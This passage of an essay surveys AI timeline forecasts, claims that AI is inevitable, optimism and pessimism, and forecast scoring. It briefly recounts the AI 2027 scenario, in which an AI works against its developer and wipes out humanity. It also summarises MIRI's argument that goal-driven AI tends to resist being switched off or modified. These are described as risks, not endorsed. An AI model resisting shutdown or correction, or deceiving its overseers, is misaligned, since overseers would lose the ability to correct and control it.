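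| AI Futures Project authors, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | Assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown |

These dates refer to different milestones, so their order doesn't show who is most optimistic about the technology. The 2023 researchers had to consider physical work, which the LEAP panelists could ignore. An Automated Coder only has to write software, so it could arrive years before AI that outperforms most lawyers and accountants. The forecasters also disagree about how quickly later milestones would follow. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher could lead within months to an AI that dominates experts in nearly everything.

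Most of the gap between 2027 and 2050 must come from differences in the events being forecast and from real disagreement about the technology, rather than from expectations about human choice. The LEAP experts put the overall chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20%. Suppose they had believed the chance would be 80% if nobody slowed AI down. To reach 20% overall, they would have had to see a 75% chance of a slowdown that kept AGI away until after 2039, since a quarter of 80% is 20%. Hardly anyone was that confident in a slowdown in the spring of 2026.

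Another answer from the same wave supports this. The median LEAP expert expected that by 2030 AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person eight hours, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The AI Futures Project thought AI might replace whole teams of software engineers at about that time. The LEAP forecasters and the AI Futures Project would probably have disagreed about the date even if both had assumed that nobody would slow AI down.

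Estimating what a policy could achieve requires two dates from the same forecaster for the same event, one with the policy and one without. The AI Futures Project has made this easier because its model has, since August, simulated the leading company's training run. The group can cut the available computing power in the model and see how far the date moves. The result will depend on the model's assumptions, but the difference between the two dates will come from the policy.

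## How a forecast date changes the choices people see

Most people hear only one forecast year, usually without the condition it depends on, and judge from it what they still have time to do. A minister who expects AGI in 2028 is unlikely to start negotiating a treaty that would take until 2032. The head of an AI company who expects it that soon may feel unable to give up even a month's lead. Many other people treat the year as fixed, like the date of an eclipse, and ask only how to get ready for it.

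Preparing is sometimes the right response. A school can't stop AI companies, so it may as well prepare its pupils. But a government can slow those companies down, and if it only prepares, it gives up that option, perhaps without noticing. According to *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, a paper on claims that AI is inevitable, people often use such claims to argue that others must adopt AI or adapt to developments that are still speculative.

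### If AGI is 2, 10 or 30 years away

| AGI arrives in | What people could hope to do first | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Company pauses, export controls, emergency plans | New laws and treaties mostly start too late |
| 2036 | Inspections of data centres, a deal with China, income support | A deal has to survive three US presidential elections |
| 2056 | New schools, tax systems and international bodies | Hardly anyone feels pressed to begin |

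If AGI were two years away, people would mostly have to rely on existing powers and promises. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for example, would start about six months before AGI at the earliest. Export controls take effect much faster, as they did for Anthropic in June.

Ten years is long enough to install monitoring equipment. It is also long enough for a student who starts a doctorate in AI safety now to finish it and spend several years in the field. It may not be long enough to agree on a treaty. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after the first atomic bomb. But governments can move faster when they are frightened, and three of them signed the partial test ban less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

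Thirty years would allow much deeper changes, but nobody in 1996 could have written good rules for today's language models. Some options also disappear while people wait. Langdon Winner wrote in 1980 that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because equipment, investment and habit later make their early choices hard to change.

People who treat a median forecast as a deadline can rule out too many options. In August 2026, Eli Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder was January 2030. By his figures, a treaty that took effect in January 2030 would have an even chance of coming before the Automated Coder.

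The forecast date also affects how valuable a lead seems. If AGI is two years away, a company that is three months ahead has a fair chance of building it first. If AGI is 30 years away, the same lead means very little, since today's leaders may not exist by then. Anthropic, one of those leaders, is only five years old. A near date therefore makes racing more tempting, but it can also make it more frightening, which is partly why Amodei called for a slowdown.

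### Forecasts that change what happens

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people believe it. Robert Merton, who named the idea in 1948, gave the example of a run on a sound bank. Customers hear that the bank is going to fail, so they withdraw their money, and it fails. A self-defeating forecast turns out wrong because people believe it. If a radio station warns of a traffic jam on the motorway, so many drivers may take other roads that the jam never forms.

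A forecast that AGI will arrive soon could hasten its arrival or delay it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) describes research on how promises about a technology attract the money, staff and legitimacy that help to fulfil them. Investors who expect AGI soon will pay for more data centres, which may bring it sooner. Belief alone can't make a forecast come true, though, because engineers must also be able to build AGI. The same forecast might instead frighten governments into slowing development.

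In that case the forecast would look wrong afterwards, because people would have prevented the event that could have confirmed it. Suppose a forecaster warns of an 80% chance of disaster unless governments act, and that acting cuts the chance to 10%. If governments act, nine times out of ten nothing happens and the public remembers a false alarm. But nothing would ever happen after a crank's warning of an imaginary danger, so a quiet outcome barely helps anyone tell a serious forecaster from a crank. Someone who initially thought the forecaster was equally likely to be either should, after a quiet outcome, put the chance that the forecaster is serious at about 47%.

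One way to judge a warning that some people acted on is to look at places where others ignored it. That comparison may not be possible with AI, since one company's system could affect everybody. Observers would then have to judge a forecaster on earlier, smaller predictions. Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons is still hard to judge because it also lacks such a comparison.

### *AI 2027* and the year in its title

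*AI 2027* centers on a human decision, but much of the attention went to its date. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that he and his co-authors wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain finds signs in 2027 that its best AI is working against it, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. If the committee keeps using the AI, AI wipes out humanity around 2030, but if it stops and builds a system that people can monitor more easily, humans survive.

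Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the catastrophic ending first, then added a second because they also wanted to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same starting point. They aimed for accuracy and said the scenario was not a recommendation, so readers had to work out for themselves what it implied about the choice.

By the authors' count, almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. Readers drew very different conclusions. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, compared the scenario to a Netflix thriller. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told The Independent that he disagreed with its timeline but thought it started important discussions. US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in May 2025 while discussing an AI arms race with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.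 In the scenario, racing leads to disaster, but readers who already believe in the race may mainly conclude that it will end soon.

Nobody seems to have polled readers on what they remembered, but the press coverage of January 2026, after the group published later dates, shows what editors thought worth repeating. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, relayed the story under a headline saying that the end was coming later. The new forecast gave dates for automated coding and superintelligence, but not for the destruction of humanity. The Independent mentioned that destruction was only one outcome, but it didn't describe the other ending or the decision that separates the two.

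In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published on 27 January, the AI Futures Project complained of "substantial errors" in newspaper coverage of its forecasts. Several newspapers had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. By that method, a forecaster whose most likely year is 2028 and whose median is 2032 would seem to have moved her forecast by four years without changing her mind. Newspapers had also attributed the default dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo, when they came from Lifland's inputs.

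The authors accepted some of the blame, since they had not displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. The coverage was right that their forecasts had moved later, but it exaggerated how far. Kokotajlo said they had moved only "a bit".

By November 2026 the group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Anyone who had dropped their plans in January because the danger seemed further off would have needed them again later that year.

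### How people argue that AI is unavoidable

Forecasters usually publish probabilities, but politicians and company heads often talk about AI's arrival as a certainty. Three recent studies examine that language.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Leach identified three recurring themes in what witnesses and senators said: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies had to lead it. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone could send the software anywhere. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said he didn't think a pause was going to happen, because companies were in a gold rush with few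 law enforcers around.

Leach overstates the effect of belief in inevitability by concluding that it led Blumenthal to think Congress could not slow AI or meaningfully shape it. Blumenthal was predicting that a pause would not happen, and a complaint about a lack of law enforcers sounds more like an argument for hiring them. In September 2023, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body should license companies developing advanced AI. Sam Altman had suggested a licensing agency at the first hearing. Congress never passed the proposal. A sense of inevitability may have been one reason, but we can't separate its effect from that of lobbying or ordinary party politics using the transcripts.

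It is also unclear who persuaded whom. Leach argues that senators took up ideas from industry witnesses. But at the first hearing, Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, two hearings before Dally used the same metaphor. Leach's paper also gives the number of witnesses as both 21 and 16, which makes it harder to judge how far industry dominated.

Leach is right that the industry's witnesses put themselves in an awkward position by calling AI unstoppable while also warning that heavy regulation would stifle it. Both claims could be true if they meant that AI will advance somewhere in the world but American companies could still lose their lead. In that case, though, a law can affect who builds AI, and perhaps how.

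*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three camps by examining one text from each. The texts are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem*, which warns of human extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is concerned with harm to marginalised communities. The paper examines what future each text describes, who would gain or lose in that future, what role science would play, and how much room there would be for human action.

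They found that the camps share a determinism, in which the future is fixed unless people adopt the camp's own remedy, whether a global off switch, free markets or grassroots resistance. However, a warning that something will happen "unless we act" is a conditional forecast, and it gives people a reason to act. The better criticism is that each camp recognises so few ways of changing course. A reader of *The Problem* might conclude that anything short of a worldwide halt is useless, and so ignore smaller measures that would help. The analysis also uses only one text per camp, which is very little material because people in the same camp often disagree.

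Barkett's material is narrower still, just two essays by company heads from the autumn of 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about 1,000 words long, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* about ten times that. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

- The author distances himself from prophecy and then prophesies.
- He makes AGI look like the next stage of history.
- He admits risks without letting them change the conclusion.
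- He makes companies like his own seem indispensable.

Altman's sentence "deep learning worked" reduces decades of bets, funding decisions and rival research programmes to a plain fact, as though nobody had chosen anything. But Altman also wrote that the path ahead needs "human will", and Amodei wrote that humanity was heading towards democracy "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett treats such qualifications as part of the same technique, so it is hard to see what either man could have written that would count against the theory.

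All this shows how people argue about AI but doesn't establish what changed anyone's decisions. Barkett says that close reading can't reveal whether an essay persuaded its audience, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers. By September 2026 both essayists were calling for a slower pace, which is also a reason for caution.

### Experiments on dates and inevitability

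Researchers could learn more by giving all participants the same facts about AI, telling a random half that AI's course is fixed and the other half that it depends on policy, and then asking both groups about regulation. Good experiments of this kind are lacking, though several have tested something similar.

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the date in a forecast changes people's views on automation. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally did not increase worry about job loss, or support for limiting automation, retraining workers or paying everyone a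 basic income. Reading any of the forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment but did not change what they wanted the government to do.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more believable. So an alarming date may fail to worry people because they don't believe it. They might react differently now that AI agents do hours of skilled work.

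The university's summaries give no effect sizes, and the study could have missed small ones. If the four groups were equal, each had 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, the margin of error for comparing two such groups is about 5.6 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real shift of three or four points.

Workers may respond more strongly to information about their own chance of losing their jobs than to the year in which experts expect AI to transform the economy. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation, and this changed the levels of taxation and government handouts the workers preferred.

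Framing can also affect support for AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found in a nationally representative survey that people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than those who read about it as a "Pandora's box". The "Pandora's box" message comes close to a claim of inevitability, because the box is hard to close once opened. But it also presents AI as dangerous, and the experiment can't show which idea accounts for the difference in support.

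The largest of these projects is reported in the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned 7,867 American adults to read a short message about AI or none, then measured their support for policies to prevent harm. Every message was about how AI works and the bias in it, so the experiments did not test the effect of messages about inevitability, though the same design would suit them very well.

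Polls show that people can feel powerless over AI and still strongly want it controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep it under human control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears for his job, told the pollsters that he could do nothing to control AI and that "it's going to evolve". He may be right about his own influence, but a government has far more.

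CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in September, found that Americans want AI development to slow down, yet most also think their country must develop it faster than China. A near forecast date makes both wishes more urgent, and the only apparent way to reconcile them is an agreement that slows both countries.

### Véliz on prediction as power

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks people trust technology forecasts far too much. Three days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Véliz (2026) argued in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* that many predictions are "power plays in disguise". An executive who says his product will be the most important in history is selling it, and customers who believe him help make the prediction come true. An executive who says his product might kill everyone may be asking for the power to control it. Véliz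 therefore sees most predictions as veiled orders, and compares believing them uncritically to obeying in advance.

Véliz recommends asking who benefits from a prediction and what evidence supports it. She also wants people to ask what an AI race is for before they ask who will win it. She reminds readers that companies have promised a future of camera glasses before, and the glasses failed because people didn't want them.

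Her suspicion is reasonable when a company is about to sell shares, as Anthropic was. But a motive doesn't make a forecast false, and some forecasters have different motives. The AI Futures Project sells no AI, and it published its November dates with a call for a pause, which would cost AI companies money. Her glasses example also works better for consumer products than for AI that a company uses in its own laboratories, because shoppers can't influence that use.

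Keeping honest forecasts from the public would also take away choices. Companies would still make private forecasts and plan around them, while voters and legislators would learn of a danger too late to do much about it. A Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), illustrates the risk. Its respondents thought transformative AI unlikely, and the researchers warn that such expectations could lead a country to invest too little in long-term safety.

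Véliz doesn't propose to silence forecasters, though, and her own advice depends on predicting what people's actions will achieve. Her claim that we can make camera glasses fail again is a conditional forecast that they will fail if enough of us refuse to buy them.

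## Optimism and pessimism about AI's future

Carissa Véliz distrusts the future that AI companies promise, but she is confident that people can refuse it. Neither "optimist" nor "pessimist" describes her well, because each word combines an expectation about how well AI will turn out if people carry on as they are with a belief about how much people can change that outcome.

A single figure for the risk from AI combines these attitudes. Suppose Ana thinks AI has a 90% chance of ending in disaster if governments do nothing and a 20% chance under a strict treaty, and that the chance of a treaty is 50%. Her overall figure is 55%. Ben puts the risk at 30% with or without a treaty. Ana sounds more pessimistic, but she thinks a treaty would cut the risk by 70 percentage points, so she has far more reason than Ben to campaign for one.

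### Four positions and who holds them

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a good outcome from AI and sees little need to steer towards it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he reached this view. Kurzweil accepts that any one technology improves quickly and then levels off, but he argues that its successor improves even faster, so overall progress keeps accelerating. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and extends it to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge, which he calls our "destiny". The founders of Mechanize hold a similar view of automation, but they also want people to speed it up.

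The investor Marc Andreessen can sound like Kurzweil. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) describes technology and markets as a machine that spirals upward forever. Jones (2023) noted in Fortune that Andreessen treats settling other planets as inevitable. But Andreessen also thinks people can obstruct this progress. He complains that bad ideas led to an effective ban on nuclear fission, and says Americans could still build the 1,000 nuclear plants President Nixon wanted whenever they decide to. He closes by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says the future is "open, not predetermined".

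Andreessen has a lot of faith in human influence, but he wants people to use it almost entirely to go faster. He thinks central planning always fails because planners lack the knowledge that buyers and sellers have, which leaves little room for a government to choose what kind of AI companies build. He calls deaths that faster AI would have prevented "a form of murder". In the manifesto, he dismisses "existential risk" as a bad idea without arguing that advanced AI would be safe. He had tried to make that argument in an essay four months earlier, saying that AI won't decide to kill anyone because it is a machine and lacks the drives that evolution gives living things.

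Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, expects nearly the opposite if people carry on as they are. In *The choice before us*, the closing chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) writes that companies will build dangerously powerful AI within years. At best, he thinks, it would do our thinking and deciding for us and leave us like spoiled children, and it might well replace us. Yet he is among the most hopeful that people can steer AI's course, and he calls the idea that AGI is inevitable "a choice masquerading as fate". He believes hard global limits could keep AI's general ability at about the human level, that these would need less international cooperation than people assume, and that humanity could still choose to go further later.

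Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are more pessimistic still about the default. Even so, the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional forecast. In MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction "upward of 90%", but only if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

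1. Companies don't design an AI's goals. They train it until it behaves well, and it may have learned to pursue something else.
2. An AI that pursues any goal persistently will tend to resist being switched off or changed, since either would get in the way.
3. Engineers normally fix such faults by trial and error, but with a superintelligence the first serious error could be the last.

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book objects that three questions about the outcome remain open: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Someone could be more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares about these questions and still be less hopeful that people can steer AI's course. Reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, felt unable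 to judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone, because experts disagree so much. But they doubted that people could delay superintelligence everywhere until it was safe, and said Yudkowsky and Soares seemed too optimistic about that.

Yudkowsky once came close to the remaining position, that the outcome will be bad and people can do almost nothing about it. In April 2022 he wrote that survival was "unattainable" and that people should aim to die with more dignity. He published this on April Fools' Day, so it is not entirely clear how literally he meant it. He also measured dignity by how much an action improved humanity's odds of survival, so even then he thought effort could help a little. By 2025 he was campaigning for an international halt. He still thought superintelligence was as dangerous as ever, but he had changed his view of what governments might do.

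| If people carry on as they are | People can change the outcome a lot | People can change it little |
|---|---|---|
| **AI will probably turn out well** | Andreessen, though mainly by speeding it up | Kurzweil |
| **AI will probably turn out badly** | Aguirre; Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025 | Yudkowsky in 2022, with reservations |

Few people who write about AI belong in the bottom right, probably because someone who thinks nothing can be done has little reason to write a book. That view may be much more common among people who don't write about AI, such as the Minnesota truck driver who told pollsters that he could do nothing to control it.

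Dario Amodei belongs on the left of the table but doesn't fit either row. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he writes that AI's basic development and many of its benefits seem inevitable, but that its risks are "not predetermined". His account of cured diseases and growing economies describes what could happen if everything goes right, not what he predicts will happen. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a much darker essay about AI that escapes control, helps terrorists, strengthens dictators and puts people out of work. His tone had changed far more than his position. He still thought the odds were good if people acted decisively, and he still called it untenable to slow the technology substantially. Less than eight months later, he asked the whole industry to slow down.

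The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) declines to make a forecast, so it fits neither row. Its *Human Development Report 2025*, subtitled *A matter of choice*, focuses on what people can choose "instead of trying vainly to predict what will happen". Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, took up this message in *AI*, an article the university published in September 2025. He calls AI an amplifier that could become a ladder or a trap. Among other things, he wants governments to buy only AI tools that have passed rigorous tests, and to help workers retrain.

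These are mostly choices about who benefits from AI. They depend on the assumptions that AI will remain a tool people use and that retrained workers will find jobs. If Aguirre is right, both assumptions could fail within years, and the most important choice would be whether to build AGI at all. So UNDP can't entirely avoid predicting, since a country needs some idea of what AI will be able to do to know which choices matter most.

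### What surveys of hope and fear measure

Most AI researchers combine optimism and pessimism about AI's future. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. So about a third of all respondents were optimistic on balance but still saw a substantial risk of catastrophe. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

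Most AI researchers are optimistic about AI's future and many fear extinction, but neither fact shows whether they think people can influence how AI develops. The survey's question about priorities comes closest to measuring this. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but they broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved more priority. People rarely ask for more of something they consider useless, so most respondents probably thought such research could help.

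In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. It found that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public predicted a somewhat or very positive effect. The question covered only the United States, a rich country that is home to most of the leading AI companies, so someone could answer "positive" and still expect AI to harm poorer countries.

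Experts may be more hopeful than the public because they know more about AI, or because people who like AI are more likely to make a career of it. The superforecasters were the most hopeful group even though they hadn't joined the panel as AI specialists, which suggests that career choice isn't the whole explanation. But if superforecasters are better educated and better paid than most people, they may be hopeful because they expect AI to benefit people like themselves.

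Even the hopeful groups expected some harm:

| Effect of AI on people's ability to | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve problems: will get better | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Form meaningful relationships: will get worse | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Answers like these also depend on how powerful people expect AI to become. Fisher and Severini point out that people debating whether AI will help or harm humanity tend to skip the earlier question of whether it will transform society at all. One panelist may predict a positive effect because she expects AI to cure most diseases, and another because he expects a useful office tool with few side effects. The first has much more reason to care about steering AI, but both give the same answer in the survey.

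### Whether mood distorts forecasts

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told MIT Technology Review that whether people expect superintelligence to be good or bad depends on whether they are optimists or pessimists. If people were asked how likely a relative is to fall seriously ill, he said, an optimist might answer 5% and a pessimist might call it certain, while a mildly depressed person would say about 40% and usually be right. Hinton described himself as mildly depressed and said that was why he was scared.

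Fisher and Severini cite Hinton's remark as a sign that experts disagree about AI's dangers partly for reasons other than the technology itself. That is a fair reading, but Hinton was also claiming, at least half in jest, that his mood makes him more accurate.

There was once good evidence for that claim. In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to judge how much control they had over a green light when they pressed a button. Students who were not depressed often thought they had control when they had none, especially if they won money when the light came on, while mildly depressed students judged more accurately. The result became famous as "depressive realism". But when Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people in 2022, they could not reproduce the result. Hinton's mood is therefore no reason to trust his forecast more, and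 not much reason to trust it less unless someone can show that his mood affected it.

Mood can affect how people judge risk. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found in 1983 that people who had just read a newspaper story about one person's death gave higher estimates of how many people die from many causes, including unrelated ones. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues prompted a national sample of Americans to feel either fear or anger about terrorism. The frightened group expected more risk than the angry group, though both feelings are unpleasant. An angry critic of AI companies might therefore give quite different odds of disaster from a frightened one.

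Wishes can also distort forecasts, though this is hard to prove. Donald Granberg and Edward Brent found that in American presidential elections from 1952 to 1980, voters who expected their own candidate to win outnumbered those who expected him to lose by about four to one. Wishful thinking is one explanation, but voters also talk mostly to people who agree with them, and some may back whoever looks likely to win. Experimenters can rule out these other explanations by deciding at random which outcome people want. In 2007 Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed such experiments and found a clear effect mainly in one kind of task, guessing whether the next card from a deck would be a winning one. They found little evidence of it in other tasks. Later, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey offered American football fans up to $50 for correctly predicting a game, and fans still favoured their own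 team.

Forecasters' wishes can bias predictions about AI more easily than predictions about football, because it takes years to find out whether an AI forecast was right. Someone who hopes AI will cure her disease may expect it too soon, and someone who has warned about AI for 20 years may be too quick to conclude that the danger is arriving. But forecasts can also differ because they cover different periods. MIRI quotes Hinton as telling governments there is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere as putting the existential risk above 50%. The second figure has no deadline, which could explain some of the gap even if he was no more pessimistic when he gave it.

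Temperament may matter more for beliefs about whether people can steer AI. In Fortune's (2023) report on his warnings, Hinton said he wasn't sure there was a solution. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's top prize with him, said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns but that Hinton was "kind of a pessimist". The two had similar knowledge and fears but differed in how much they hoped something could be done.

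### What people gain from their forecasts

Almost everyone who makes public forecasts about AI has something to gain from them. Andreessen's firm invests in technology start-ups, which would lose value if governments held AI back. Organisations that warn of extinction depend on donors who find the warning credible, and Yudkowsky and Soares had a book to sell.

Company heads can profit from fear as well as hope. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, calls Amodei's essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as much a marketing message as a prophecy. Businesses want reliable, controllable models, so Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it sell them. Amodei also presents Claude's "constitution", a document about how the model should behave, as an important defence against several of the dangers, and the constitution helps set Claude apart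 from its competitors. Kahn doesn't think Amodei is insincere. Quartz is harsher, describing Amodei as a billionaire begging society to restrain the gold rush he is helping to lead.

People on each side also dismiss the other by questioning its motives. Fisher and Severini quote Andreessen as dividing pessimists into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists", by which he means chief executives who want regulation to protect them from new competitors. They also cite the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace techno-optimism to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics.

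These charges may be true of some people, but they only affect how much to discount those people's claims. Judging what AI will do takes other evidence. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AI will cure most cancers within ten years, and an executive announces that it will. If he would have said so whatever he believed, your estimate should stay at 30%, because his interest in the claim doesn't make it false. Now suppose he would certainly make the announcement if it were true but only half the time if it were false. Your estimate should rise to 46% (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5)).

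A forecast deserves more weight when the forecaster sacrifices something to make it. Hinton gave up a post at Google, though he was 75 and might have retired soon anyway. Amodei's warnings are harder to weigh because they could bring Anthropic both customers and burdensome regulation.

### Fatalism and neglect

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, since people who hold that belief will not try to prevent doom. He also blames sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 for a backlash that made AI risk a partisan issue. Bengio likewise worried that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help.

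In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares argues that softened warnings do more harm than frank ones. He thinks campaigners who talk about deepfakes or chatbot-assisted terrorism when they really fear extinction tend to sound confused or dishonest, and that the laws they win won't stop anyone from building superintelligence. He recalls dinners at which such campaigners raised the danger of terrorists using AI, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about AI that improves itself and wipes us out. Soares says many frank conversations in Washington since mid-2023 have been encouraging.

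Soares and Amodei offer little evidence beyond their own experience. Officials who agree to dine with Soares may already be unusually worried, and he admits that he has no expertise in politics. The backlash Amodei describes might have happened without the sensational voices, because AI companies had begun to spend heavily and politicians had begun to see AI as a contest with China.

Research on frightening messages about other subjects is more informative. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, mostly from studies of health, with more than 27,000 people in total. Frightening messages worked on average, leaving the typical recipient with attitudes, intentions or behaviour closer to what the message recommended than about 61% of people who did not receive one. They worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger, and the researchers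 found no circumstances in which they backfired.

A small experiment from 1965 shows why the second part matters. Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some of them gruesome, and urged them to get a free vaccination. About 3% of those who received only the booklet did, compared with about 28% of those who also received a campus map showing the health centre and a request to plan a time to go. The plan was not enough on its own, since nobody in a group that received it without a warning got vaccinated.

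Fear can also make people more willing to spread the word about a problem but less willing to work on it. In a 2024 experiment with more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues compared 11 ways of encouraging action on climate change. A message full of dire consequences increased people's willingness to share information on social media the most, but it made them do less of a tedious online task that paid for planting trees. If people respond to warnings about AI in the same way, an alarming book could attract a lot of attention but prompt relatively little effort.

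The opposite argument is that optimists neglect dangers because they expect things to work out. Amodei complained in January that many American policymakers were unconcerned about AI's risks. Here again, the kind of optimism matters. In a 1991 study of 25 women in a weight-loss programme, Gabriele Oettingen and Thomas Wadden reported that those who expected to succeed lost about 26 pounds more than those who didn't. But those with the most positive daydreams about being slim lost about 24 pounds less than those who imagined the future more soberly. The sample was too small for the exact figures to mean much, but other studies by Oettingen have found a similar pattern in students looking for jobs and patients recovering from surgery.

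In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that fear is not enough to motivate people and that "we need hope as well". The research supports him if he means hope that action will work. A vivid picture of cured diseases gives people a different kind of hope, which might even encourage them to wait for the cures.

Applying these findings to AI takes some care, because most of the studies asked people to do something within their own power. A frightened student, for example, could walk to the health centre. A frightened reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can write to a legislator or join a protest, but can't sign a treaty or switch off a data centre. A few hundred executives and officials can do those things, and none of these experiments tested how fear affects them.

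## How accurate predictions about AI have been

Forecasts of AI progress one to three years ahead have been fairly accurate, and their most common mistake has been to expect too little progress. The record for forecasts made decades ahead is thin, and many older predictions of human-level AI named years that have already passed.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for the other probabilities she gives. Judging this takes many forecasts, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions should fail about three times in ten. Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

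The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards forecasters for being calibrated and also for committing themselves. Count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract the forecast, and square the result. Then average over all the questions. Here is a made-up example:

| Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% that a company releases its model by June | It did | (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 |
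| 60% that the model beats its rivals | It didn't | (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 |

The forecaster's average score is 0.20, slightly better than the 0.25 she would have scored by always saying 50%. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Exaggerating her confidence would make her expected score worse. If she believes something is 70% likely, she can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.25 if she says 90%.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so a fair comparison must be between people who answered the same ones, or between their answers and a simple rule such as "nothing will change". Nobody can score a conditional forecast whose condition fails. For instance, if companies or governments deliberately slow AI down, the AI Futures Project's current dates will never count for or against the group.

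### One year ahead

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, invited people to make forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, later analysed the 421 entries with the survey's organisers. The entrants came mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so the survey mostly tested people who already expected fast progress.

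| Question | Starting figure given | Median forecast | Result |
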